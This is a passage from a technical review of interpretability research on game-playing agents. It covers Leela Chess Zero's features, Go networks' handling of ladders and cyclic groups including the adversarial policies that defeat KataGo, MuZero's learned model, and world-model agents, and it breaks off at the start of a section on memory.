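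They then asked why Leela prefers another move, and the answer seemed to involve White's own pawn on g2, which has no part in the mate.

| Move | Original position | Pawn removed from the board | Pawn feature removed at g2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, mate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The pawn protects White's queen on h3. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network therefore does not prioritize moving the queen, and call this "defensive fixation". Without the pawn feature, a later feature for queen exchanges weakens by 37%, which they take as a sign that the queen now appears unprotected.

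The table supports the first step, that the pawn affects the choice, but the explanation doesn't fit all of the results. Taking on d7 also moves the queen out of danger, yet the probability of this move fell almost to zero. Its raw score fell from 1.95 to −2.24, so the drop isn't just due to the probabilities having to sum to one. The proposed intermediate steps also have small effects. Steering against the queen-exchange feature, even with $\alpha = -2$, raised the probability of mate by only 3.6%, while removing the pawn feature raised it by more than 60 percentage points. Most of how the pawn affects the move is still unexplained. Sandmann and colleagues had also found that excessive caution hides winning moves, but they tested thousands of puzzles, while this analysis covers only one position.

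Lin and colleagues give four more cases, including one that traces the look-ahead from the rook's mating square on h4 back to the knight sacrifice on g6. They also compared the 100 most influential features for each of the two most probable moves across many positions. The average overlap, measured as shared features divided by all features in either list, was 7.05%, or about 13 shared features. It was 1.6% when the network strongly preferred one move and 13.7% when both moves started from the same square. Leela thus seems to evaluate moves largely in parallel, which agrees with Cruz's finding that a look-ahead head processed two lines independently. Neither result shows a step that compares the lines before the policy head.

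### An agent that has to discover the rule

Chess shows everything relevant on the board. In the Game of Hidden Rules, an agent has to infer what it can't see. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a six-layer transformer on a simple version. The board holds nine objects, and the agent sorts them into four buckets. One of two hidden rules applies in each episode:

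| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The agent sees only whether the game accepts each move, not which rule applies. Since the rules differ for every shape, one rejection is enough to identify the rule. The agent first learned to produce valid moves by imitating a program, then improved through actor-critic reinforcement learning. In the episodes Tan and colleagues show, it tries one rule and switches after a rejection. Its weights are fixed during these episodes, so it must work out the rule from the record of earlier moves in its input.

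They trained an SAE on the activations at the points where the agent chooses its move and, for each concept, grouped the features that predicted it with at least 80% precision. At least one feature in the group was active in 78.5% of the relevant decisions for the chosen shape and 100% for the chosen bucket. But false positives accumulate across a group, so when any feature in a bucket's group was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51.3% of the time.

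The success with buckets is also unsurprising, because the network must encode the bucket it is about to output. The training loss also rewarded the SAE for predicting the agent's action scores. Some individual features are more informative. One is active when the agent sends a circle to bucket 1 at the start of an episode, a move that succeeds about half the time. It does not respond to the same move later, when the agent already knows that rule 2 applies and the move always succeeds, so it seems to mark a guess rather than just the action. Tan and colleagues did not steer or remove any features, so it is unknown whether the agent uses this one to keep track of what it knows. One could test this by removing the feature during the first move and seeing whether the agent still switches after a rejection.

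### Agents beyond board games

Few studies have applied dictionary learning to other agents. DuPlessie's work on features for Ms. Pac-Man is one example. Hilton and colleagues had earlier applied a related method, factorization, to their CoinRun agent, but it yields a handful of directions instead of thousands. Researchers have begun to apply similar methods to robot policies, and *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) warns against assuming that these policies' activations split into clean features.

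Finding interpretable features does not always require a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Taufeeque and colleagues trained SAEs on the 32 channel activations at each square in their Sokoban agent's layers, and each interpretable feature they identified was already present in a single channel. This helps explain why they could later trace the agent's plans from the channels and weights alone.

### Features from networks that imitate people

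Much of the evidence about chess features comes from networks trained without a reward. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary of 8,192 features on Maia-3, which imitates human players, and annotated the first 20 features from each layer of the dictionary. Because the features are in arbitrary order, this sample is fairer than a selection of good examples. Many of the features activate on the squares involved in forks, pins and other tactics.

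Experiments on its predecessor, Maia-2, provide causal evidence. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) selected positions where Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move at a high one. Probes for 172 chess concepts averaged about 96% accuracy, with little change across ratings, so the weaker play did not come from missing concepts. Strengthening SAE features related to the relevant concept raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features. Retraining only the output layer raised it to 82.8%, so steering recovered only part of what the network could use.

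These results show that dictionary features can influence a chess network's moves, but they are weaker evidence about which features reinforcement learning produces. Any network that predicts chess moves must represent where the pieces are and how they move, whether it learns from human games or from search. Features about the value of a position could differ more, because Maia learns to reproduce human mistakes and Leela learns from searches for winning moves. The Othello network that Karvonen and colleagues studied did not need to represent which moves were good.

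Monroe and colleagues used the same architecture for Maia-3 and for a Leela network trained on the results of searches in self-play games, so the two can be compared directly. One could train a dictionary on each network, run both networks on the same positions and match the features that respond to the same squares. Leela features without a match in Maia-3 would be the best candidates for something Leela learned from search.

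## Go networks and their blind spots

Leela Chess Zero misses some mates that its middle layers have found, but few people could exploit that in a game. People can reliably exploit a weakness in how Go networks judge whether stones are about to be captured, which is one of the first things a beginner learns to judge.

### Liberties, ladders and cycles

Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a board, normally 19 by 19, and try to control more of it than the opponent. Stones of one colour that are adjacent along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A group with only one liberty left is in atari, and the opponent can capture it by filling that liberty. An eye is an empty space that a group encloses, and a group with two separate eyes cannot be captured because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

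In this small position, X is a black stone, O is a white stone and a dot is an empty point:

```
. O O O O O .
O X X X X X O
O X O O O X O
O X O O . X O
O X O O O X O
O X X X X X O
. O O O O O .
```

Black's 16 stones form a ring whose only liberty is the empty point inside. Whoever moves next plays there and captures either the whole ring (if White) or the eight white stones inside it (if Black). A group that connects back to itself in a loop, like this ring, is called cyclic.

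If a white stone replaces the ring's top-left stone, the other 15 black stones are still connected and have one liberty. The white stones inside are still cut off, because stones do not connect diagonally. The only important difference is that the black group now has two ends.

In a ladder, the defender extends a group that is in atari, giving it two liberties, and the attacker fills one of them to put it back in atari. These moves repeat diagonally across the board until the group reaches the edge and is captured, or meets another of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, and escapes.

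### Go terms in two networks

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, used players' comments to look for Go concepts in networks. They collected 10,000 games that volunteers had annotated move by move, and labelled each position with any of 30 common Go terms that appeared in its comment. For cuts, eyes, ladders and walls, they also wrote rules to detect the pattern on the board.

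They then trained linear probes on every layer of two policy networks. One had learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games and played at a strong amateur level. The other was ELF OpenGo, which learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. The table gives the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a position whose comment contains the term than to one whose comment does not. Guessing would give 0.5.

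| Term | Meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone that approaches a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | Standard local sequence of moves | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko | Repeated capture and recapture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | Threat to capture on the next move | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | Enclosed empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut | Move that keeps two groups apart | 0.64 | 0.65 |
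| Force | Demand an immediate reply | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The patterns defined by rules were much easier to predict, with averages of 0.96 and 0.98, and the probes found them in early layers. The terms from the comments were easiest to predict in later layers. Tomlin and colleagues take this as a sign that the later layers encode abstractions similar to those in the commentary.

The labels make the individual scores hard to interpret. Commentators often don't mention an atari that both players can see, so a low score for "atari" is poor evidence that the network fails to represent it. A high score can also mislead, because terms like "pincer" and "joseki" belong mostly to the opening, and a probe could predict them partly by detecting that the board is nearly empty. Even the ordinary word "opponents", which served as a control, scored 0.85 and 0.89. Still, Go terms were significantly more predictable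 than control words overall, and the trained imitation network did better than a random one. The probes don't show whether either network uses this information to choose moves.

### Ladders and hand-built inputs

Both of these networks are convolutional. A typical convolution combines each point with its eight neighbours, so information moves one point per convolution. A ladder breaker 12 points away needs at least 12 convolutions to affect the choice of move, and the network has to learn to pass the information along separately in each layer, because its layers do not share weights. Counting liberties is hard for a similar reason. A group can have any shape, and the network has to combine information from all of it without counting the same empty point twice.

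KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, helps its network with both problems by using ordinary code to analyse the board first and adding the results to the network's input (Wu 2020, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). Some input channels mark stones with one, two or three liberties. Others mark stones that a ladder can capture, moves that would catch the opponent in a ladder, and areas that are safe even if their owner keeps passing. When Wu removed these inputs and two minor optimizations for the end of the game, training took about 1.55 times as long to reach the same strength.

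These inputs limit what researchers can conclude from KataGo's activations. If a probe on layer 20 can identify which stones have two liberties, the network may only have preserved that information from its input. Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, therefore studied Leela Zero, an open-source replica of AlphaZero's predecessor for Go. Leela Zero's input contains only the stones in the last eight positions and whose turn it is.

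Du made 50 pairs of boards on which the network could start a ladder, and placed a ladder breaker on one board of each pair. The network typically gave the ladder move a probability of 39.7% without the breaker and 3.4% with it. Du then patched activations from the network's run on the board with the breaker into its run on the other board. Patching channel 118 in the first five of the network's 40 blocks produced 79.9% of the full change in log probability, enough to reduce a probability of 39.7% to about 5.6%. Patching the next most important channel produced 15.7% of the full change.

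Each block contains two convolutions, so information can travel two points per block. The network therefore detects the breaker about as early as possible. Channel 118 seems to mark a stone on the relevant diagonal, but it does not detect the ladder itself. When Du moved one of the attacker's stones so that there was no ladder, the channel barely changed, while the move probabilities changed completely. Something else in the network must detect the ladder.

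This is good causal evidence for one channel's role, but only on artificial boards and for ladders running in one direction. Other researchers found similar channels for the other directions. How the network computes channel 118 is less clear, since 154 layer-channel combinations together recovered only 31.5% of the effect.

In another experiment, Du predicted from the network's weights that it would be more likely to pass when the third row from the bottom had many attractive moves. The policy head computes the score for passing mostly from the top edge of the board, but that row also contributes. The network was two to three times as likely to pass on such a board as on rotated copies of it, although rotation makes no difference in Go.

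### An adversary that beats KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found the best-known weakness of Go networks by training a program, the adversary, to beat one particular opponent. The adversary learned in much the same way as AlphaZero, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the weights. The adversary trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo. As it improved, it moved on to stronger versions, and KataGo was then given more search.

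The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but a hand-written rule about passing stopped it completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the patched program, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. This one won by capturing cyclic groups, and it also beat KataGo without the patch:

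| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. More search helps it against the adversary, but not enough to be a practical defence. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, each from the last point where it could still have won, and gave it a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five. The adversary plays badly. It ranked as a novice on a public server, and amateurs beat it.

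In a typical game, the adversary sacrifices a small group in one part of the board. KataGo surrounds it with stones that connect into a loop, and the adversary slowly surrounds the loop from outside. For most of the game KataGo predicts a more than 99% chance of winning, and often its estimate falls only one move before the capture. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, even someone who had played for a few months might have found a move that saved KataGo's stones.

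Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, programs that a novice should practically never beat. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, including one in which the bot started with nine extra stones. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

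### Counting around a loop

The games show that several programs share the weakness, but they don't show what goes wrong inside the networks. In the comments on the post *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggests that the network counts liberties by passing messages along a group. Each stone adds its own liberties to the count it receives from one side and passes the total to the other. This works if the group has ends, because the messages stop there. In a cyclic group, the messages would keep going round, and the network would count the same liberties again.

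In the small position above, suppose the messages travel clockwise, one stone per convolution. One lap of the ring takes 16 convolutions. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked has 40 blocks with two convolutions each, so a message could complete five laps and raise the liberty count from one to five. If the top-left stone were replaced, the count would stay at one.

A method that tracked where each liberty came from would avoid the error but be harder to learn. Wu estimates that large cyclic groups whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training would rarely penalise the simpler method.

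The error must be subtler than this arithmetic, because KataGo's input would correctly mark the ring as having one liberty. But the input does not count liberties beyond three, and strong players care less about literal liberties than about how many moves a capture would take. In a comment on Du's post, Wu also suggests that the networks miscount eyes in the same way. This would explain their confidence, since counting one eye twice would make a group appear to have two eyes, which almost always makes a group safe.

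Wu's evidence is behavioural. When Wu edited positions to break the cycle but left the inner group surrounded, KataGo's misjudgement disappeared. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo also badly misjudged cyclic groups. The edits show that the cycle matters, but a network could be sensitive to cycles without counting anything twice. Wu is more than 70% confident that the double-counting account is broadly right.

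Wang and colleagues found that, partway through its training, the adversary won when KataGo played without search by capturing large groups that had few liberties and were mostly not cyclic. This suggests that cycles are only part of the problem, although the strategy almost never worked against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's activations on pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, with a complete cycle in one and a broken cycle in the other. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the entire board. The same channels did not stand out when the cycle was already broken in both positions, but they did when the researchers compared the network with a later version trained on cyclic positions.

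This comparison shows which channels differ, but not why. KataGo's evaluation also changes sharply when the cycle breaks, so any channel that carries the evaluation would differ too. These channels change over the whole board, which fits an overall evaluation better than a count passed along a group. Wang and colleagues say the channels may not be the root of the problem, and they did not test whether altering them would improve KataGo's evaluation.

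A direct test could start with Leela Zero, since its input contains no liberty counts. Researchers could look for a signal that grows from layer to layer around a complete ring but levels off around a broken one. Because a message completes fewer laps of a larger ring, the overcount should be smaller there. They could also copy the activations at a single point from the broken ring into the complete one at every layer. If Wu is right, this should stop the messages at that point and correct the evaluation. Wu recommends looking at eyes first, because the network only needs to count to two. In early 2023, Du said that one group had looked into a problem related to liberty counting but had made little progress.

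### Three attempted defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each of them.

KataGo's developers had already tried the first defence. From December 2022, they started a small share of its training games, initially 0.08%, from positions with cyclic groups. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. For the third, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which any two parts of the board can exchange information within a single layer. The transformer reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits.

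The table shows how often the adversaries won. The 27% comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Program | Earlier adversaries | New adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before the defences | 97% at 4,096 visits | – |
| Added positions, December 2023 | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| Added positions, May 2024 | – | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of training | Low single digits | 81% at 512 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
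| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

In the nine-round row, the two figures for new adversaries come from two different programs. The one that won 81% needed less than 5% of the computation that went into the defended program, but it won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits.

All the new adversaries in the table capture cyclic groups, though the groups vary in size, position and what they enclose. To a person, these variations are minor and no harder to defend against. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without a cycle, which won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. In this attack, KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. KataGo's input marks moves that break this rule, but only in the current position, so the network still has to predict the problem before it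 gives the stones away.

Tseng and colleagues conclude from the transformer result that convolution does not cause the weakness. They suspect self-play, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never learn to punish the mistake. The result counts against the part of Wu's hypothesis that attributes the weakness to passing information between neighbours, although a transformer could still learn to count that way. Wu had declined to predict whether transformers would do better. Tseng and colleagues also cite another group's network, which combines convolution with a transformer and was more robust on a set of cyclic positions but still vulnerable.

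The rarity of cyclic groups does not fully explain the weakness either. In the nine-round defence, 18% of the training games were against an adversary that builds cyclic groups, and the program still lost to new versions of the attack. It apparently learned to recognise particular kinds of loop without learning a method that works for all of them. The single-point patching test could show whether a retrained network still counts around the loop or has learned separate corrections for the loops in its training games.

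## What MuZero's learned model represents

AlphaZero's search relies on the rules of the game, but MuZero, its successor at DeepMind, learns a model of the game from experience and searches inside that model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports that MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it in Go, and set a new record on a benchmark of 57 Atari games. The positions in MuZero's search tree are arrays of activations, so people can't read them as they can the positions in AlphaZero's tree.

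### Two imagined steps

MuZero has three functions, each of them a neural network. The representation function $h$ turns the observations so far into a latent state $\tilde s^0$, which stands in for the real position. The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and a possible action and outputs a predicted reward and the next latent state. The prediction function $f$ does the job of AlphaZero's network and outputs move probabilities and a value:

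$$\tilde s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, \tilde s^k) = g(\tilde s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (\mathbf{p}^k, v^k) = f(\tilde s^k)$$

The superscript $k$ counts imagined steps. Suppose a Pong agent considers moving its paddle up twice. It encodes the recent frames as $\tilde s^0$. Applying $g$ to $\tilde s^0$ and "up" gives the latent state $\tilde s^1$ and a reward of 0. Applying $g$ to $\tilde s^1$ and "up" gives $\tilde s^2$ and a reward of 1 for winning the point. $f$ gives $\tilde s^2$ a value of 0.5. With $\gamma$ = 0.9, the estimated return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.5, or about 1.3. The search makes many such estimates and combines them as AlphaZero's does.

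To train the three functions together, MuZero takes a stretch of a game it has played, encodes the start, and applies $g$ to the actions it really took for $K$ steps (five in the original work). The loss compares its predictions with what happened:

$$l = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(\boldsymbol{\pi}_{t+k}, \mathbf{p}^k)\Big] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $u$ is the observed reward, $z$ is the game's result or an estimate of the return from that step, and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the share of search visits each action received. No term compares the latent state with the board or the screen. If the pattern on a wall never affects the reward, the latent state can leave it out.

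### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, supplied a theory for this approach. Planning methods use a model to update estimates of value. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a value to each state, one update is

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma v(s')\big]$$

where the policy chooses $a$ and the model supplies the reward and the next state $s'$. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions, if they produce the same update for every combination of the two.

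Suppose an action leads to state B, which has a value of 4, but a learned model predicts C or D with equal probability, and their values are 2 and 6. The model is wrong about the next state every time, but the average value is still 4, so a planner that uses these values gets the same answer from the learned model as from the true dynamics. The answers could differ under a second value function. If it assigned 4 to B, 1 to C and 3 to D, the updates would use 4 under the true dynamics and 2 under the learned model.

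Each additional function or policy can rule out more models. Grimm and colleagues prove that $m$ suitably independent policies and $k$ independent functions leave at most $|S|(|S||A| - mk)$ transition probabilities free, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, a model has 360 free transition probabilities before any are ruled out. With four policies, five functions leave at most 200 free, and ten functions leave only the true model.

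MuZero's latent states are even less constrained, because they need not correspond to real game states. Two agents could therefore play equally well with latent states that encode different things, and a mismatch with the real game is not necessarily a mistake.

In *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021), de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues studied MuZero on MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The encoded states formed a bent and stretched map of the car's true positions and speeds, although training had used only rewards. They then traced one episode through the latent space twice, first by encoding every observation with the representation function $h$, then by encoding only the first observation and applying the dynamics function $g$ from there. The two paths ran through different regions. This need not harm the agent's play, since the prediction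 function $f$ could give the right values in both, but what the network learns in one region may not carry over to the other.

### Policies outside the training data

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how close training comes to value equivalence. They used Cart Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, as well as Lunar Lander and Breakout, and trained 20 to 30 agents for each. For a sequence of $n$ actions, they compared the rewards the game gave with the rewards $\hat r$ that the model predicted:

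$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\right|$$

Because this measure concerns rewards, a model cannot fail it merely by using an unusual representation.

The errors were close to zero for short action sequences but grew with length, even when the actions came from the agent's own policy. They were also larger for sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training gave very inaccurate value estimates for the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits planning, because a search cannot identify a better policy if the model's value estimate for it is wrong.

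To see how much the model contributes to planning, He and colleagues replaced the value network with random play inside the model. They ran the search with and without the policy prior, the move probabilities from $f$ that normally guide the search. Without the prior, the search partly worked in Cart Pole, though far less well than a search with the real game's dynamics, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior, it did better than the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

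The prior helps by keeping the search mostly to actions like those in the training data, where the model is more accurate. In the search formula given earlier, with 100 visits and $c$ = 1, an untried action gets a bonus of 5 if its prior probability is 0.5, but only 0.1 if it is 0.01. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues confirmed that the model's errors were smaller along the paths that the search explored with the prior. However, the prior also makes it harder for the search to find a good action that the policy network underrates.

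This is a harsh test because random play consists largely of sequences the agent would not choose. In Lunar Lander, the imagined play could also run for 128 steps, although the model was unrolled for only 10 during training. The complete agents, with their value networks, played much better than their policy networks alone.

MuZero's learned model looks better in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues let MuZero search for up to ten seconds a move, about a hundred times as long as in training, and it did as well as AlphaZero, which searches using the real rules. Jinke He and colleagues suggest that the model's main benefit may be a richer way to compute policies and values, much like the repeated ticks in the Sokoban agent. Their results support this for the three games they tested, but it is a less convincing explanation of the Go result.

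### Pictures of imagined positions

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, tried to make the latent states visible. They trained MuZero with a decoder $d$, a network that turns a latent state back into an observation, and added two terms to the usual loss $L_{\text{MuZero}}$:

$$L = L_{\text{MuZero}} + \lambda_d L_d + \lambda_c L_c$$

The decoder loss $L_d$ compares the decoded picture with the real observation. The consistency loss $L_c$ compares the latent state that $g$ predicts with the one that $h$ produces from the real observation. Guei and colleagues used both losses for the Atari games but only the decoder loss for 9×9 Go and Gomoku, a game won by getting five stones in a row.

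| Game | Score without decoder | Score with decoder | Effect of very large searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go | 1,000 | 1,089 | Better play |
| Gomoku | 1,000 | 1,049 | Better play |
| Breakout | 383 | 359 | Worse play |
| Ms. Pacman | 3,733 | 4,529 | Worse play |
| Pong | 20.1 | 19.7 | No change |

The board-game scores are Elo ratings, with the agent without a decoder fixed at 1,000.

In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were accurate for the first few imagined steps and blurry after 20. The Atari pictures were worse from the start, with the ball missing in Breakout and the ghosts blurred in Ms. Pacman. Beyond five steps, the number used in training, the imagined Atari games diverged from the real ones, while the imagined board games still roughly matched them.

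Guei and colleagues also decoded part of a Gomoku search tree. Because MuZero lacks the rules, the tree included a stone on an occupied point and moves after the end of the game. The decoded images of these positions were blurry. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, but the predicted value still favoured Black. In a larger test, the values stayed accurate for about ten steps after the end of a game. The latent state can thus preserve who won even when it decodes to a nonsensical board.

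To explain how MuZero plays well with a flawed model, Guei and colleagues point out that the search averages many value estimates. If action $i$ has a true value $\mu_i$ and the estimates have errors $\delta_{i,j}$, the average over $n_i$ visits is

$$\bar X_i = \mu_i + \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\delta_{i,j}$$

Averaging value estimates can cancel their errors. For example, if the true value is 0.5, estimates of 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3 are all wrong, but their average is exactly 0.5. In Go, averaging over 15 or 30 steps greatly reduced the error. In Pong it made little difference, apparently because the errors mostly had the same sign. However, an error that affects all actions equally does not change which action looks best.

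The search "corrects" errors only loosely, since it never compares the model with the game. Guei and colleagues measured the averages along games the agent had actually played and compared them with the network's own value for the real position. A search also explores moves the agent would rarely play, where He and colleagues found larger errors that may not cancel. The decline in Breakout and Ms. Pacman after thousands of simulations suggests that the errors eventually stop cancelling in those games.

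### Whether the decoder changes the model

The decoder loss also trains $h$ and $g$, which pushes the latent state to keep the information needed to reconstruct the picture. The original MuZero has no such loss. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Hamrick and colleagues found that adding a reconstruction loss left MuZero's performance about the same but made its model more accurate. Guei and colleagues likewise found no consistent effect on playing strength. In Go, ratings ranged from 919 to 1,131 as they varied the weights of the two losses, with no clear trend.

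Agents of similar strength can have different latent states, as value equivalence shows. In Breakout, the decoded frames were mostly wrong when the weight $\lambda_d$ was 15 or less and much better from 25 upwards. The consistency loss also made them clearer. Part of this improvement may come from better training of the decoder itself, but de Vries and colleagues had proposed both losses specifically to reshape the latent space. The frames are therefore good evidence about MuZero trained with a decoder, but weaker evidence about MuZero trained without one.

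A cleaner method would be to train an ordinary MuZero, freeze it, and then train a decoder on its latent states. The decoder would be a large probe, with the usual risks. If it produced similar pictures, the added losses would matter less.

Even a perfect picture does not show that the agent uses the information in it, and the same is true of a successful probe. Nor does a missing object show that the agent has no information about it. The ball in Breakout covers only a few of the picture's 9,216 pixels, so leaving it out adds little to the decoder's error, and an agent that scores 359 points presumably has some information about where the ball is.

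### Agents that reconstruct what they see

For agents in the Dreamer line, the decoder is part of the original design. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, describes the general scheme. A recurrent state $h_t$ summarises the past, an encoder combines it with the new observation $x_t$ to produce a latent state $z_t$, a dynamics model predicts $\hat z_t$ without seeing the observation, and a decoder reconstructs the observation:

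$$h_t = H(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \quad z_t \sim q(z_t|h_t,x_t), \quad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t|h_t), \quad \hat x_t \sim p(\hat x_t|h_t,z_t)$$

Dreamer agents train a policy on imagined episodes and do not search when they act. Decoding one of these episodes into images does not change the agent, but the images can contain details that the policy ignores. According to *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), training for reconstruction alone may preserve irrelevant detail.

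Reconstruction does not guarantee accurate predictions either. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a model faithful if different states have different latent states and if predicting in latent space agrees with encoding what happens next. They turned de Vries and colleagues' comparison into a score, latent rollout consistency (LRC). It is the $R^2$ between the latent states that the model predicts from the start of an episode and those it encodes from the real observations, so 100% is perfect.

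They tested DreamerV3 and two agents without decoders, TD-MPC2 and LeWM. TD-MPC2 learns to predict rewards and values, as MuZero does, while LeWM learns only to predict its own latent states and gets a planner afterwards. The table shows some results for a task in which the agent swings a pole upright on a cart.

| Agent | Input | LRC, 10 steps | LRC, 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | True state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
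| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2 | One image and true velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM | True state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM | One image and true velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 earned almost the same reward when its 30-step predictions were nearly worthless. LeWM predicted 30 steps well from an image and velocities but could not do the task, which takes more than 30 steps. With ordinary images, DreamerV3's score after 10 steps fell to 63.8%. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the reward-trained agents' policy and value networks may compensate for poor predictions.

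Decoding alone can miss such failures. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider added noise to the transitions of a perfect simulator but left its encoding of the state intact, probes still recovered the state perfectly, while LRC and reward fell. But a low LRC does not prove that a model is useless. A prediction that lands in a different region of the latent space lowers the score even if its value is correct. The test episodes also used random actions, which may differ from those the trained agents would choose.

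### Editing the latent state

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) tried to test directly whether two other models that predict Atari frames, IRIS and DIAMOND, use the information they represent. In Breakout, a linear probe on IRIS predicted the ball's horizontal position with an $R^2$ of 0.85, but a probe on the part that compresses each frame reached 0.83, so the later layers, which predict what happens next, added little. When Zhang shifted the activations along the probe's direction, larger shifts changed the model's predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96.

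Zhang's evidence does not establish the conclusion that the model uses the ball's position. A larger push in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The test also measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to the right place. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which an edit to the hidden state should start an alternative course of events that the model continues by itself. For example, an edit that moves the ball left should also change where it bounces several steps later.

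*Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka, 2025) provides causal evidence about DreamerV3's behaviour. Sobotka searched for small subnetworks that store and act on memories, and found some that kept full task performance with as little as 0.16% of the agent's parameters. Edits based on these subnetworks changed the agent's behaviour as intended 90% of the time on average. If so few parameters are enough, much of what DreamerV3 learns in order to reconstruct its observations is probably unnecessary for choosing actions in those tasks.

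## Memory in recurrent agents: maps of places and models of other agents

An agent needs memory, like the subnetworks that Sobotka found in DreamerV3, whenever its current observation lacks relevant information. Suppose a sign at the start of a corridor shows which way to turn at the far end. At the junction, an agent without memory sees the same image whatever the sign showed, so it turns correctly only half the time. A recurrent agent can store the direction in its hidden state. Training doesn't specify what this state should contain, so the agent could store a picture of the sign or a single number for left or right and earn the same reward.

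Probes can show what a hidden state encodes, and in the Sokoban agent they revealed plans. Researchers can also study memory by erasing everything older than a certain number of steps to see whether the agent still succeeds, or by copying the hidden state into another agent to see what that agent can do with it.

### Finding the way without sight

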